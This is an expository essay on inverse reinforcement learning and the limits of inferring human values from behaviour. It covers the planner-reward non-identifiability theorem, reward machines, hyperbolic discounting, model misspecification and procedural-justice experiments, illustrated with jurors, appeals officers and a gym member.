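One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any compatible pair into the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So if the simplest compatible pair has length $K$, each degenerate pair has length at most $K + c$, where $c$ is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the observer little reason to reject the degenerate pairs.

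Putting a minus sign in front of both parts of the correct pair $(p, R)$ gives a more alarming wrong pair, $(-p, -R)$. It describes someone who wants the exact opposite of what the real person wants and pursues it exactly backwards. This pair also produces identical behaviour, and its description is about as short as the correct one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They present this as a conjecture, and their main argument for it is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large this bias is for each good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate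 than for wine. A peer reviewer of an earlier version thought the paper had not justified the assumption behind this argument, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

The conjecture could well be false. The correct pair might be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, just as the true laws of physics might be the shortest summary of every experiment. But it would then be shorter than the degenerate pairs by at most $c$, and more data could not widen the gap, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that always make the same ones. Armstrong explains in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that people attribute preferences here in order to satisfy them. The choice between pairs matters a great deal for that purpose.

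### Two histories and three explanations

The following example, which Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss, applies the theorem to path-dependent judgments. Suppose a reviewer approves a decision if it came about through history $h_1$, but overturns the same decision if it came about through history $h_2$. Let overturning be worth 0 to her. At least three pairs fit her behaviour.

| | Worth of approving after $h_1$ | Worth of approving after $h_2$ | Her planner |
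|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one | +1 | −1 | Rational |
| Pair two | +1 | +1 | $h_2$ provokes a mistake |
| Pair three | −1 | −1 | $h_1$ provokes a mistake |

In pair one, she cares about the history. In the other two she doesn't, and one of the histories leads her astray.

Suppose an AI system takes over her work and reviews one decision after each history. If it acts on pair one, it approves after $h_1$ and overturns after $h_2$, as she did. If it acts on pair two, it approves both times, and if it acts on pair three, it overturns both times. Its loss is the highest total reward it could have achieved under her true reward function minus the total it did achieve. For example, if pair two is true, the highest total is $1 + 1 = 2$. A system that acts on pair three gets $0 + 0 = 0$, so its loss is 2.

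| | Pair one is true | Pair two is true | Pair three is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts on pair one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| System acts on pair two | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| System acts on pair three | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Pair one looks like the safe choice only because the table leaves out its reversed version, in which approving is worth −1 after $h_1$ and +1 after $h_2$, and the woman picks the worse verdict every time. Copying her never loses more than 1 in the cases the table lists, but it loses 2 if the reversed version is true. With all four possibilities open, any fixed plan could lose 2, the most a system can lose in this example. Tossing a coin for each verdict gives an expected loss of exactly 1 in every case, and no other plan has a better guarantee. This agrees with a general bound that Tom Everitt and co-authors proved in 2017 and that Armstrong and Mindermann apply to planners: without assumptions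 about the planner, no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the largest possible one.

Watching the woman for longer wouldn't help. Each pair predicts her behaviour with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{pair two} \mid \pi)}{P(\text{pair one} \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(\text{pair two})}{P(\text{pair one})},$$

and the observer ends up with whatever odds she started with. Nor does simplicity help much. Any description of the woman needs a clause that begins "if $h_2$". In pair one the clause is in the reward function, and in pair two it is in the planner, but it is about equally long in both places.

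An example in the appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper has almost the same form. They add a yes-or-no flag to each state, which records whether an AI system has manipulated the person, perhaps with drugs or propaganda. The person behaves differently when the flag is on, and her behaviour fits two explanations. She may be rational in both conditions, with wants that depend on the flag, or her wants may be the same throughout and the system may have overridden them.

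### Changing the labels

Suppose the decision is the refusal of a building permit and the woman is an appeals officer. In $h_1$ the city held a hearing, and in $h_2$ it did not. Most people would choose pair one without much thought, since she objects to refusals without a hearing.

Now suppose the woman is on the jury of a music contest and is deciding whether to give a violinist a provisional place in the final. $h_1$ is "the violinist performed last" and $h_2$ is "the violinist performed first". Hardly anyone would choose pair one this time.

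The officer and the juror follow the same policy, the same pairs are compatible with it, and the table of losses is the same. A method that looks only at the pattern of behaviour, and ignores what the labels mean, must therefore give the same answer for both. If one of them is expressing a value and the other is making an error, that answer is wrong for one of them.

People separate the cases using what they know about hearings and running orders. Broome's test relies on this knowledge, so nobody could apply it to histories known only as $h_1$ and $h_2$.

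An observer who knows that the running order shouldn't matter still has to choose between pairs two and three. The violinist may have deserved the place and been underrated when she played first, or she may not have deserved it and been overrated when she played last. A system that confuses these pairs loses 2, whereas one that copies the jury's bias loses 1. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would avoid the guess by leaving approval and overturning unranked.

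Real officers and jurors differ in many other ways. The officer might push for a law that makes hearings compulsory, and the juror, once she learns about the effect, might ask for shuffled recordings. These are good clues, and a sensible observer would use them, but only by assuming that the juror's request reflects what she wants better than her scores do. The theorem applies to her whole policy, including her requests, so the request could in principle be the mistake.

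### Why more situations don't help

Inverse reinforcement learning has a more familiar ambiguity that is easier to deal with. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that a large set of reward functions could usually explain it. For example, if a bakery and a newsagent are both to the left of a crossing, a man who turns left there every morning may want either one. An observer can find out which by waiting until one of them moves.

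Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an experimenter can learn by repeatedly changing the environment, like a psychologist who rearranges a maze and watches what the mouse does. Some ambiguity always remains, but it is mostly harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the units and the starting point have changed. A mouse that cares about nothing could also behave in any way, so no experiment can exclude a constant reward function. An experimenter who can choose any environment can remove the rest of the ambiguity in fairly few experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtained a similar result for agents that choose somewhat randomly. The observer needs to see them act on the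 same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for future rewards.

Both results depend on knowing how the agent gets from rewards to actions. Without that knowledge, more environments just give the observer a longer policy to explain. Suppose the reviewer has to pay a fee $k$ to overturn a decision, and after $h_2$ she keeps overturning as long as $k$ is below 1. This threshold measures how much she cares about the history if pair one is true, or how strong her mistake is if pair two is true. The observer can't tell which from the data, because the data are the same in both cases.

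### What people already agree on

The theorem allows any planner, including one that makes a nurse spend forty years doing the opposite of what he wants. Nobody believes that people plan this way. People constantly judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree. For example, few would conclude that someone with a high social security number just has a taste for expensive wine.

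Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people who agree about someone's values must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable want and what counts as a mistake. The theorem is much less limiting in practice, because a system could infer a lot about people's values using assumptions that almost everyone shares. The juror's case looks easy because nearly everyone shares the relevant assumption.

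However, people don't agree about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. Finally, they cite a 1983 survey study as evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. This suggests that judgments about what counts as an error can themselves depend on presentation order. If an observer asks the juror whether she endorses her scores, her answer may depend on what he asked her first.

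Perhaps a machine could pick up the shared assumptions from people, for instance by training on what they write. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. When language models of the time, including GPT-4o, inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences correlated highly with people's. But the models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, and people tend to make the same mistake about one another. Copying human assumptions is a good strategy only where they are right, and a system that copied this mistake would presumably lean towards pair one and might treat the juror's bias as a taste for late performances.

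Researchers have also proposed more general assumptions, such as that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that this isn't enough, because someone who consistently minimises the opposite of what we think she wants also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks.

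In their experiments, they simulated agents with various biases in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to infer each agent's planner and rewards together. When the network started from a model of an optimal agent, a planner using the inferred rewards earned about 86% of the maximum reward on average. Without that start, it earned about 3%. Yet the network without that start better predicted what the agents would do in new worlds. For the optimal agent, for example, its accuracy was 72%, against 64% for the other network. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that had learned almost nothing about the agents' rewards.

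Assuming that people eventually learn to do what is best for them doesn't solve the problem either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, under a weak version of this assumption, an observer can in general recover only a person's preferred action in each state. If the state includes the history, the reviewer's preferred actions are to approve after $h_1$ and overturn after $h_2$. This gives pair one again, whatever the labels mean, so a juror's permanent bias would count as a value.

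Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more forgiving standard called resource rationality, which treats people as making good use of limited time and attention. An observer who uses it gives more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. If the juror's preference for late performances faded when she had an hour to think, this observer would conclude that it was probably an error. That seems sensible if people get closer to their values by thinking longer, but sometimes they may just get better at making excuses.

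### What richer data would have to assume

Ratings and comparisons can provide information that actions don't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out which ambiguities remain under different kinds of feedback, and notes that combining sources can remove some of them. But rating is also behaviour, so an observer needs a model of how a person's ratings relate to what she wants. The juror's statement "I was wrong to mark her down" helps only if the observer assumes that the juror is more reliable in retrospect than while scoring.

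Looking inside the person may not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and call because her cards suggest that she will win. Or she may want Bob, and call because his confident manner suggests that he will win, which she hopes will make him feel good about himself.

Suppose an observer could read the program that Alice runs. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. These are different programs. The first looks like the program of someone who wants money, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The parts of a human brain have no labels, so the observer has to decide what each one represents before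 she can tell a goal from a miscalculation. The labels on $h_1$ and $h_2$ raised much the same problem.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She then sees it succeed $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 80\%$ of the time. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, whose option really succeeds 80% of the time, would make choices with exactly the same probabilities. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore never tell the two users apart. Experiments that interfere with what a person experiences can do better, within limits.

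Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on it, but a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because she is already sure the option is good and dismisses the failures. The experiment can therefore reveal this bias if the user was confident enough beforehand. It can't reveal a bias that makes a user overlook some successes but notice every failure, because a run of forced failures looks the same to her as to an unbiased user.

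The experiment also assumes that both users care only about how often an option succeeds. A woman might keep going back to a struggling restaurant because the owner once fed her for free when she was out of work. She would notice every bad meal and return anyway, and the test would misclassify her loyalty as confirmation bias.

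## What can be recovered once assumptions are added

A man who walks to the bakery every morning probably wants bread. The theorem about planners and rewards doesn't rule out that he hates bread and plans very badly, but people ignore this possibility because they assume others are fairly good at getting what they want. A machine that makes the same assumption can recover much of what people value, including values that depend on history. However, it can't recognise mistakes that depend on history, so researchers have also tried assuming a particular bias or learning the bias from data.

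### Learning a reward machine from behaviour

A reward machine tracks selected facts about the past so that the reward for a step can depend on them. In a standard example, a robot has to patrol rooms A, B, C and D in that order. Its reward machine has four nodes, one for each room that could come next. If the robot goes from A to B to C, the machine moves to the node for "D comes next", and the robot can earn a reward by entering D. If it goes straight from A to D, the machine is still at "B comes next", and entering D earns nothing.

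In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) asked whether an observer could work out such a machine by watching the robot. The observer knows the map and which room each cell of the floor belongs to. She also knows the prefix tree policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \sigma)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each cell $s$ after each sequence of rooms $\sigma$. She does not see the rewards or the nodes.

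Shehab and colleagues assume that the robot behaves optimally, apart from a built-in bonus for varying its actions. The past then affects its behaviour only through the current node. If $u(\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches after $\sigma$, then

$$\pi(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi^*(a \mid s, u(\sigma)).$$

Their Lemma 1 follows immediately. If the robot behaves differently in the same cell after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. For example, a robot in room C heads for D if it has been through A and B, but for B if it has skipped B, so the sequences ABC and AC lead to different nodes.

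The algorithm collects every such pair of sequences. It then finds the smallest machine that separates the two sequences in each pair, starting with one node and adding more as needed. Finally, it uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

Shehab and colleagues proved that the observer never needs sequences longer than $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of cells and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes. With that much data, the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that a robot with either machine would behave the same way after every sequence that can occur in this building.

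In the proof, the true machine and the learned one run side by side. At any moment, the robot's cell and the two machines' nodes form one of at most $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations, so a longer sequence must return to a combination that has already occurred. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination. Any difference between the machines that appears on a long sequence therefore also appears on a shorter one.

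For the 16-cell patrol, the limit is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps, but sequences of six steps were enough. The algorithm found six machines, which differed only in the names of the three non-starting nodes.

In the 2025 version, someone still has to tell the algorithm which room each cell belongs to. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement, but the same limit on the length of sequences still applies. In one test, a warehouse robot moved back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The algorithm was given only the cells the robot passed through and what it did next, and it correctly sorted the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else.

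They also found a way to use much less data. The algorithm tries to halve the remaining candidate machines with each question by asking about pairs of histories that about half of them treat as equivalent. With the larger of two samples of candidates, it found the right machine in every trial of the warehouse task by the time histories were 12 steps long. Random questions had achieved almost nothing by 20 steps.

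This method's algorithm keeps whatever parts of the history change the agent's behaviour, so designers don't have to choose which parts to include in the state themselves, as is normally required.

### Histories that leave no trace in behaviour

Lemma 1 doesn't work in reverse, since an agent can behave the same way after two histories that it values very differently. In another test from 2025, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. It received a reward of 1 at every step after succeeding, but if it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, its later actions didn't affect its reward, so it moved at random. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted this behaviour.

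People can be in the same position. If the city allows no appeals, a woman whose application failed without a hearing may go home just as she would have after a fair hearing, so her behaviour won't show that she minds the lack of one.

The theorem also requires data on what the agent does after every history that could occur. A robot that varies its actions will eventually produce every such history, but an office with fixed rules won't. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) studies a related problem, in which history affects what happens next. It describes a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. However many records the planner collects, they can't show whether the delays would have continued. Murjani and Patel prove that if two models make the same predictions about everything a given policy can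 produce, data from that policy will never change the odds between them. They also provide an algorithm that checks for this problem and can identify the missing experiment, which for the freight planner is a single shipment on the route just after a late one. Similarly, an observer who wants to know whether an appeals officer cares about hearings needs at least one case without a hearing.

Even an experimenter who could arrange any number of cases could not recover some values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition for recovering rewards up to a constant from two environments into one that is easy to check. They also proved that the method fails if any part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the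 person does. A gardener's choices may show that he would rather read than dig when it rains, but not how much he minds the rain.

Much of the history that people care about is outside their control in this way. An appeals officer usually doesn't decide whether the city holds hearings. Her rulings may show that when there was no hearing, she would rather overturn a refusal than uphold it. But they would be the same whether she wanted the city to hold more hearings or fewer. A system that learned only from her rulings and then took over scheduling would have no basis for deciding how many hearings to hold.

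### How a bias becomes a value

Lemma 1 fails for a person whose biases depend on history. Shehab and colleagues assume an optimal agent and don't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their method rather than one of their results.

Suppose a juror cares only about how well a violinist played, but an order effect makes her 80% likely to put him in the final if he performed last and only 60% likely if he performed first. Her values don't depend on the running order, so the correct reward machine has one node. But because she behaves differently after the two histories, the algorithm requires them to lead to different nodes, which rules out the correct machine at the first step.

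The algorithm then looks for rewards to explain the difference. If nothing after the verdict matters to her, and the bonus for varied behaviour has its standard weight of 1, the probability of each verdict is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The inferred advantage of giving him the place is therefore

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39 \ \text{ if he played last}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41 \ \text{ if he played first}.$$

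The finished machine would have a node for "performed last", where a place in the final is worth about 0.98 more. More data would only make this figure more precise.

The same calculation gives the right answer for an appeals officer who objects to refusals without a hearing. It may give the wrong answer for a colleague who makes the same rulings but trusts a file more after a hearing only because hearings expose errors. The colleague has made no mistake, but he doesn't value hearings for their own sake either. In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent might need a memory: the task itself may depend on the past, or the agent may need the past to work out what is going on now. Their method is meant for the first kind of memory. Applied to the colleague, it would record his caution as a value, and a system that used the result might require a hearing even when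 a recording had already settled the facts.

### Someone who joins a gym

An observer might do better by assuming the right bias. One well-studied candidate is hyperbolic discounting of future rewards. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$ for some fixed $\gamma$. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Unlike exponential discounting, it also makes people change their minds as time passes.

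Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. A woman can buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. If she buys it, she can exercise, which has a reward of −16, and then enjoy the benefits, which have a reward of 30. Or she can go home after all. Her discount is $1/(1+t)$, so before she buys the membership, the plan to buy it and exercise is worth

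$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1.$$

This is better than going home. But once she has bought it, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

and going home is better.

Because her preferences reverse, it is no longer clear what acting optimally would mean for her. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, which would behave identically under exponential discounting.

| Agent | How it decides | What it does |
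|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Follows the plan that looked best at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve | Picks the best-looking plan at each step, and ignores that it may not follow it later | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees what it will do later, and plans around that | Goes home without buying |

The resolute agent is another counterexample to Lemma 1. After buying a membership, she still discounts from the moment of purchase, so exercising is worth $-\tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 2$ and she exercises. But if a friend gives her a membership and her planning starts inside the gym, exercising is worth −1 and she goes home. Her behavior in the gym therefore depends on her history, even though her reward function does not.

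Skalse and Abate then add some randomness, so that each agent usually but not always takes the action that looks best to it. They consider an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how the agent discounts and plans. For naïve and sophisticated agents, she can learn only how much better one action looks to the agent than another in each state.

That is not enough to work out what the agent should do if it discounted consistently. In nearly every environment, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount matches the agent's own over the first step.

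We can construct such a twin from the gym example, although the paper doesn't. Suppose the observer knows that the woman is naïve.

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| She likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Inside the gym, exercising looks worse than going home by 1 in both cases, since $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$ and $-1 + 0 = -1$. At the front desk, buying looks better than going home by 1 in both cases, either because she wants to be fit and expects to exercise, or because she just likes being a member and expects to go straight home. The two women would therefore behave identically, even in how often they slip.

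Suppose an assistant wants to help the woman follow the plan that is best without discounting. If she wants to be fit, it should get her to exercise, because that is worth $-16 + 30 = 14$ once she is in the gym. If she likes being a member, it should leave her alone. The assistant cannot determine from her behaviour which to do, even though it has correctly identified her bias.

For such cases, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest and reporting how large that loss could be. Most existing methods instead pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the reward functions that fit the data and treat it as the truth. If the two readings of the woman are the only ones, pushing her to exercise loses at most 1 and leaving her alone could lose 14, so the assistant should push.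 This approach is reasonable, but its result depends on which readings the assistant considers, since pushing could be much worse if exercise might also injure her.

It also assumes that her reluctance inside the gym is an error. One could equally say that her plan at the desk was the error, because she underestimated how unpleasant exercise would feel. Someone has to decide which of her preferences should count, because, as Skalse and Abate point out, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another once preferences reverse over time.

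### Learning the bias from examples

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can draw absurd conclusions. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine built to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

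Shah and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the bias itself, assuming that it stays the same across similar tasks. If the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks, the algorithm learns from those tasks how the person plans, then uses this to infer the rewards in the others. If the observer assumes only that the person is close to optimal, the algorithm infers the rewards and how the person plans at the same time.

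Some of their simulated agents were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version. The table compares how much a planner would earn using the rewards inferred by each method.

| What the algorithm assumed or learned | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 67% |
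| Assumed that the agent was optimal apart from random noise | 80% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |

Learning from known rewards helped most with some of the agents that were most like the woman in the gym. For naïve hyperbolic discounters with noise, it achieved 98%, compared with 77% for assuming noise alone.

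However, the learned planners were neural networks that planned only approximately, which worsened the results. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning model recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the two learning methods reached about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and that researchers would need to combine data with existing knowledge about human biases, at least for now. They did not test the method on people.

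The assumption that someone has the same biases across tasks is also a strong one, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. For judgments of history, the version with known rewards would require cases where everyone already agrees on what the judge wants. A contest could create such cases by playing jurors two identical recordings, since a juror who cares only about the music should score them the same. It is harder to think of a similar case for hearings without first assuming whether hearings matter.

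Some later researchers went back to specifying biases by hand. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer more about that person's rewards than if that person acted optimally, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

This sounds paradoxical, but the gym shows how it can happen. Let $e$ be the reward for exercising and $b$ the later benefit. Suppose the observer knows that the woman is naïve, that she discounts by $1/(1+t)$, and that buying a membership has a reward of −1. She buys one and then goes home, which reveals that

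$$-1 + \frac{e}{2} + \frac{b}{3} > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e + \frac{b}{2} < 0.$$

Doubling the first inequality gives $e + \tfrac{2b}{3} > 2$, and subtracting the second leaves $\tfrac{b}{6} > 2$, so the benefit must be worth more than 12 to her. If a woman who didn't discount at all bought a membership and exercised, the observer would learn only that $e + b > 1$. The observer learns more from the naïve woman's failure to exercise because it limits how pleasant exercise can be for her, so only a large benefit could have made her buy the membership. But this conclusion depends on knowing that she doesn't enjoy being a member for its own sake.

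### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which departures from the standard models an observer can tolerate.

Suppose an observer infers a person's rewards from their actions. If she assumes that the person is perfectly optimal, she can't tolerate any error in that assumption. She can tolerate some error if she instead assumes that the person is more likely to take better actions, with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how reliable the person is. She will then still learn which policies are optimal, provided that the person would take the best actions most often whatever their rewards were. If she also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, she must be right about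 everything in her model of the person's choices except the value of $\beta$.

A jury whose only errors are random lapses meets the condition for learning the optimal policies, but one that favours late performances doesn't, because in close cases it will usually give the place to the wrong musician. In clear cases the bias may not change the verdict. If the violinist deserved his place, the juror who gave it to him 80% or 60% of the time, depending on his slot, was right more often than wrong in both. An observer using the noisy model would correctly conclude that he should have the place, but her estimate of how much the juror wanted him in the final would still be wrong.

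Other mistaken assumptions can be much more harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about how the person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the environment, can infer rewards that are far from the true ones. On their measure of the difference between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, the error can reach about 0.5 however small the mistake is.

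The reason is easiest to see for discounting. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of $\gamma_1$ and finds a reward function $R$ that fits. Then for any function $\Phi$ that assigns numbers to states,

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

fits equally well, because the additions cancel out over time. But if the true discount factor is $\gamma_2$, they don't quite cancel, and every visit to $s'$ has an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.95$, $\gamma_2 = 0.94$ and $\Phi(s') = 1000$, the extra reward is 10. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, so can the error.

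Skalse and Abate also show that, under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards, an arbitrarily small change in someone's behaviour can produce a large change in the inferred rewards. They note that the proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, and so behave almost randomly whatever they want. This problem may not matter much in practice.

Hong and colleagues proved a similarly bad result before obtaining a more hopeful one. When actions can vary continuously, a person who differs only slightly from the assumed model can still lead the observer to a very wrong reward function. But the proof constructs a person who deviates at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

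They then assumed that behaviour responds to rewards in a well-behaved way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour},$$

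where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The condition sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

Their experiments supported the hopeful result. In three small mazes, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and small errors in the assumed model of these people led to small errors in the inferred rewards. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how these people played, the inferred reward became more accurate.

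Hong and colleagues show that a small mistake about someone's discount factor has a small effect on the predicted behaviour, and so on the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate show that such a mistake can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Both results can hold because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes additions like $\gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In their experiments, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad.

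So if an observer already knows which features of a case a juror cares about, and only needs to estimate how much, a modest order effect will probably distort the estimate only modestly. This doesn't help much if the observer is trying to find out whether running order is one of those features.

| Assumption | What becomes identifiable | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| The person is near-optimal, and history affects her behaviour only through her rewards | A reward machine that produces the same behaviour, given data on enough histories | A bias that depends on history, or a belief based on it, looks like a value |
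| She plans in a known way and has the same rewards in several suitable environments | Her rewards up to a constant, if no part of the situation changes regardless of what she does | Data from more environments won't correct the error |
| She discounts the future hyperbolically, in a known way | How much better each action looks to her than the alternatives, but not what she would do if she discounted consistently | A slightly wrong discount can lead to very wrong rewards |
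| She has the same biases across tasks, and is either close to optimal or has known rewards in some of them | Fairly accurate rewards in simulations, but with no guarantee | The observer may mistake biases for values, or values for biases |
| The model of her is nearly right, the data single out one answer, and her behaviour is log-concave | Her rewards, with an expected error limited by the error in the model | A tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the rewards |

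## Experiments that change the procedure and keep the outcome

An appeals officer's rulings can't show whether she wants the city to hold more hearings, because the city decides that. An experimenter can decide it herself. She gives one group of people a hearing and another group none, announces the same decision to both, and asks how fair it was or whether they accept it. If chance alone determines who goes into which group, the average difference between their verdicts,

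$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[v(x, p)] - \mathbb{E}[v(x, p')],$$

estimates how much procedure $p$, compared with $p'$, changes the verdict on outcome $x$.

However, people judge the outcome they have in mind. Someone who is still waiting for a decision may welcome a hearing because it could help her win. In that case, the two groups are judging different prospects. Several well-known experiments on procedure have this flaw.

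### Control over the case and control over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started this line of research in the 1970s. They separated process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments in a dispute, from decision control, which is influence over the result (MacCoun, 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*).

| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the decision |
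|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and a mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A judge |
| Inquiry | An investigator | The investigator |

The woman who wanted a building permit had some process control at her hearing but no decision control. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various disputes and ways of resolving them, and left out labels such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to people wanting to keep whatever influence they can when they have to give up the decision. On this view, people value a hearing only to the extent that it improves their chances of getting the outcome they want.

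The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, unbiased, accurate, open to correction, ethical and representative of the people it affects. Most later experiments have focused on representation in the form of voice, the chance to state one's case before a decision is made.

Van Prooijen, Ståhl and colleagues (2012), in *Injustice for All or Just for Me?*, asked 150 Swedish students to imagine competing with an equally qualified colleague, Robin, to take charge of an important client. Some read that they could present their case to the management first, and others read that they couldn't because they were away on business and time was short. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who could present their case rated the procedure 4.56 on average, and those who couldn't rated it 2.28.

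The difference is large, but the story stopped before management chose anyone. A candidate who presents her case presumably has a better chance of getting the job, so the students may partly have been rating their chances.

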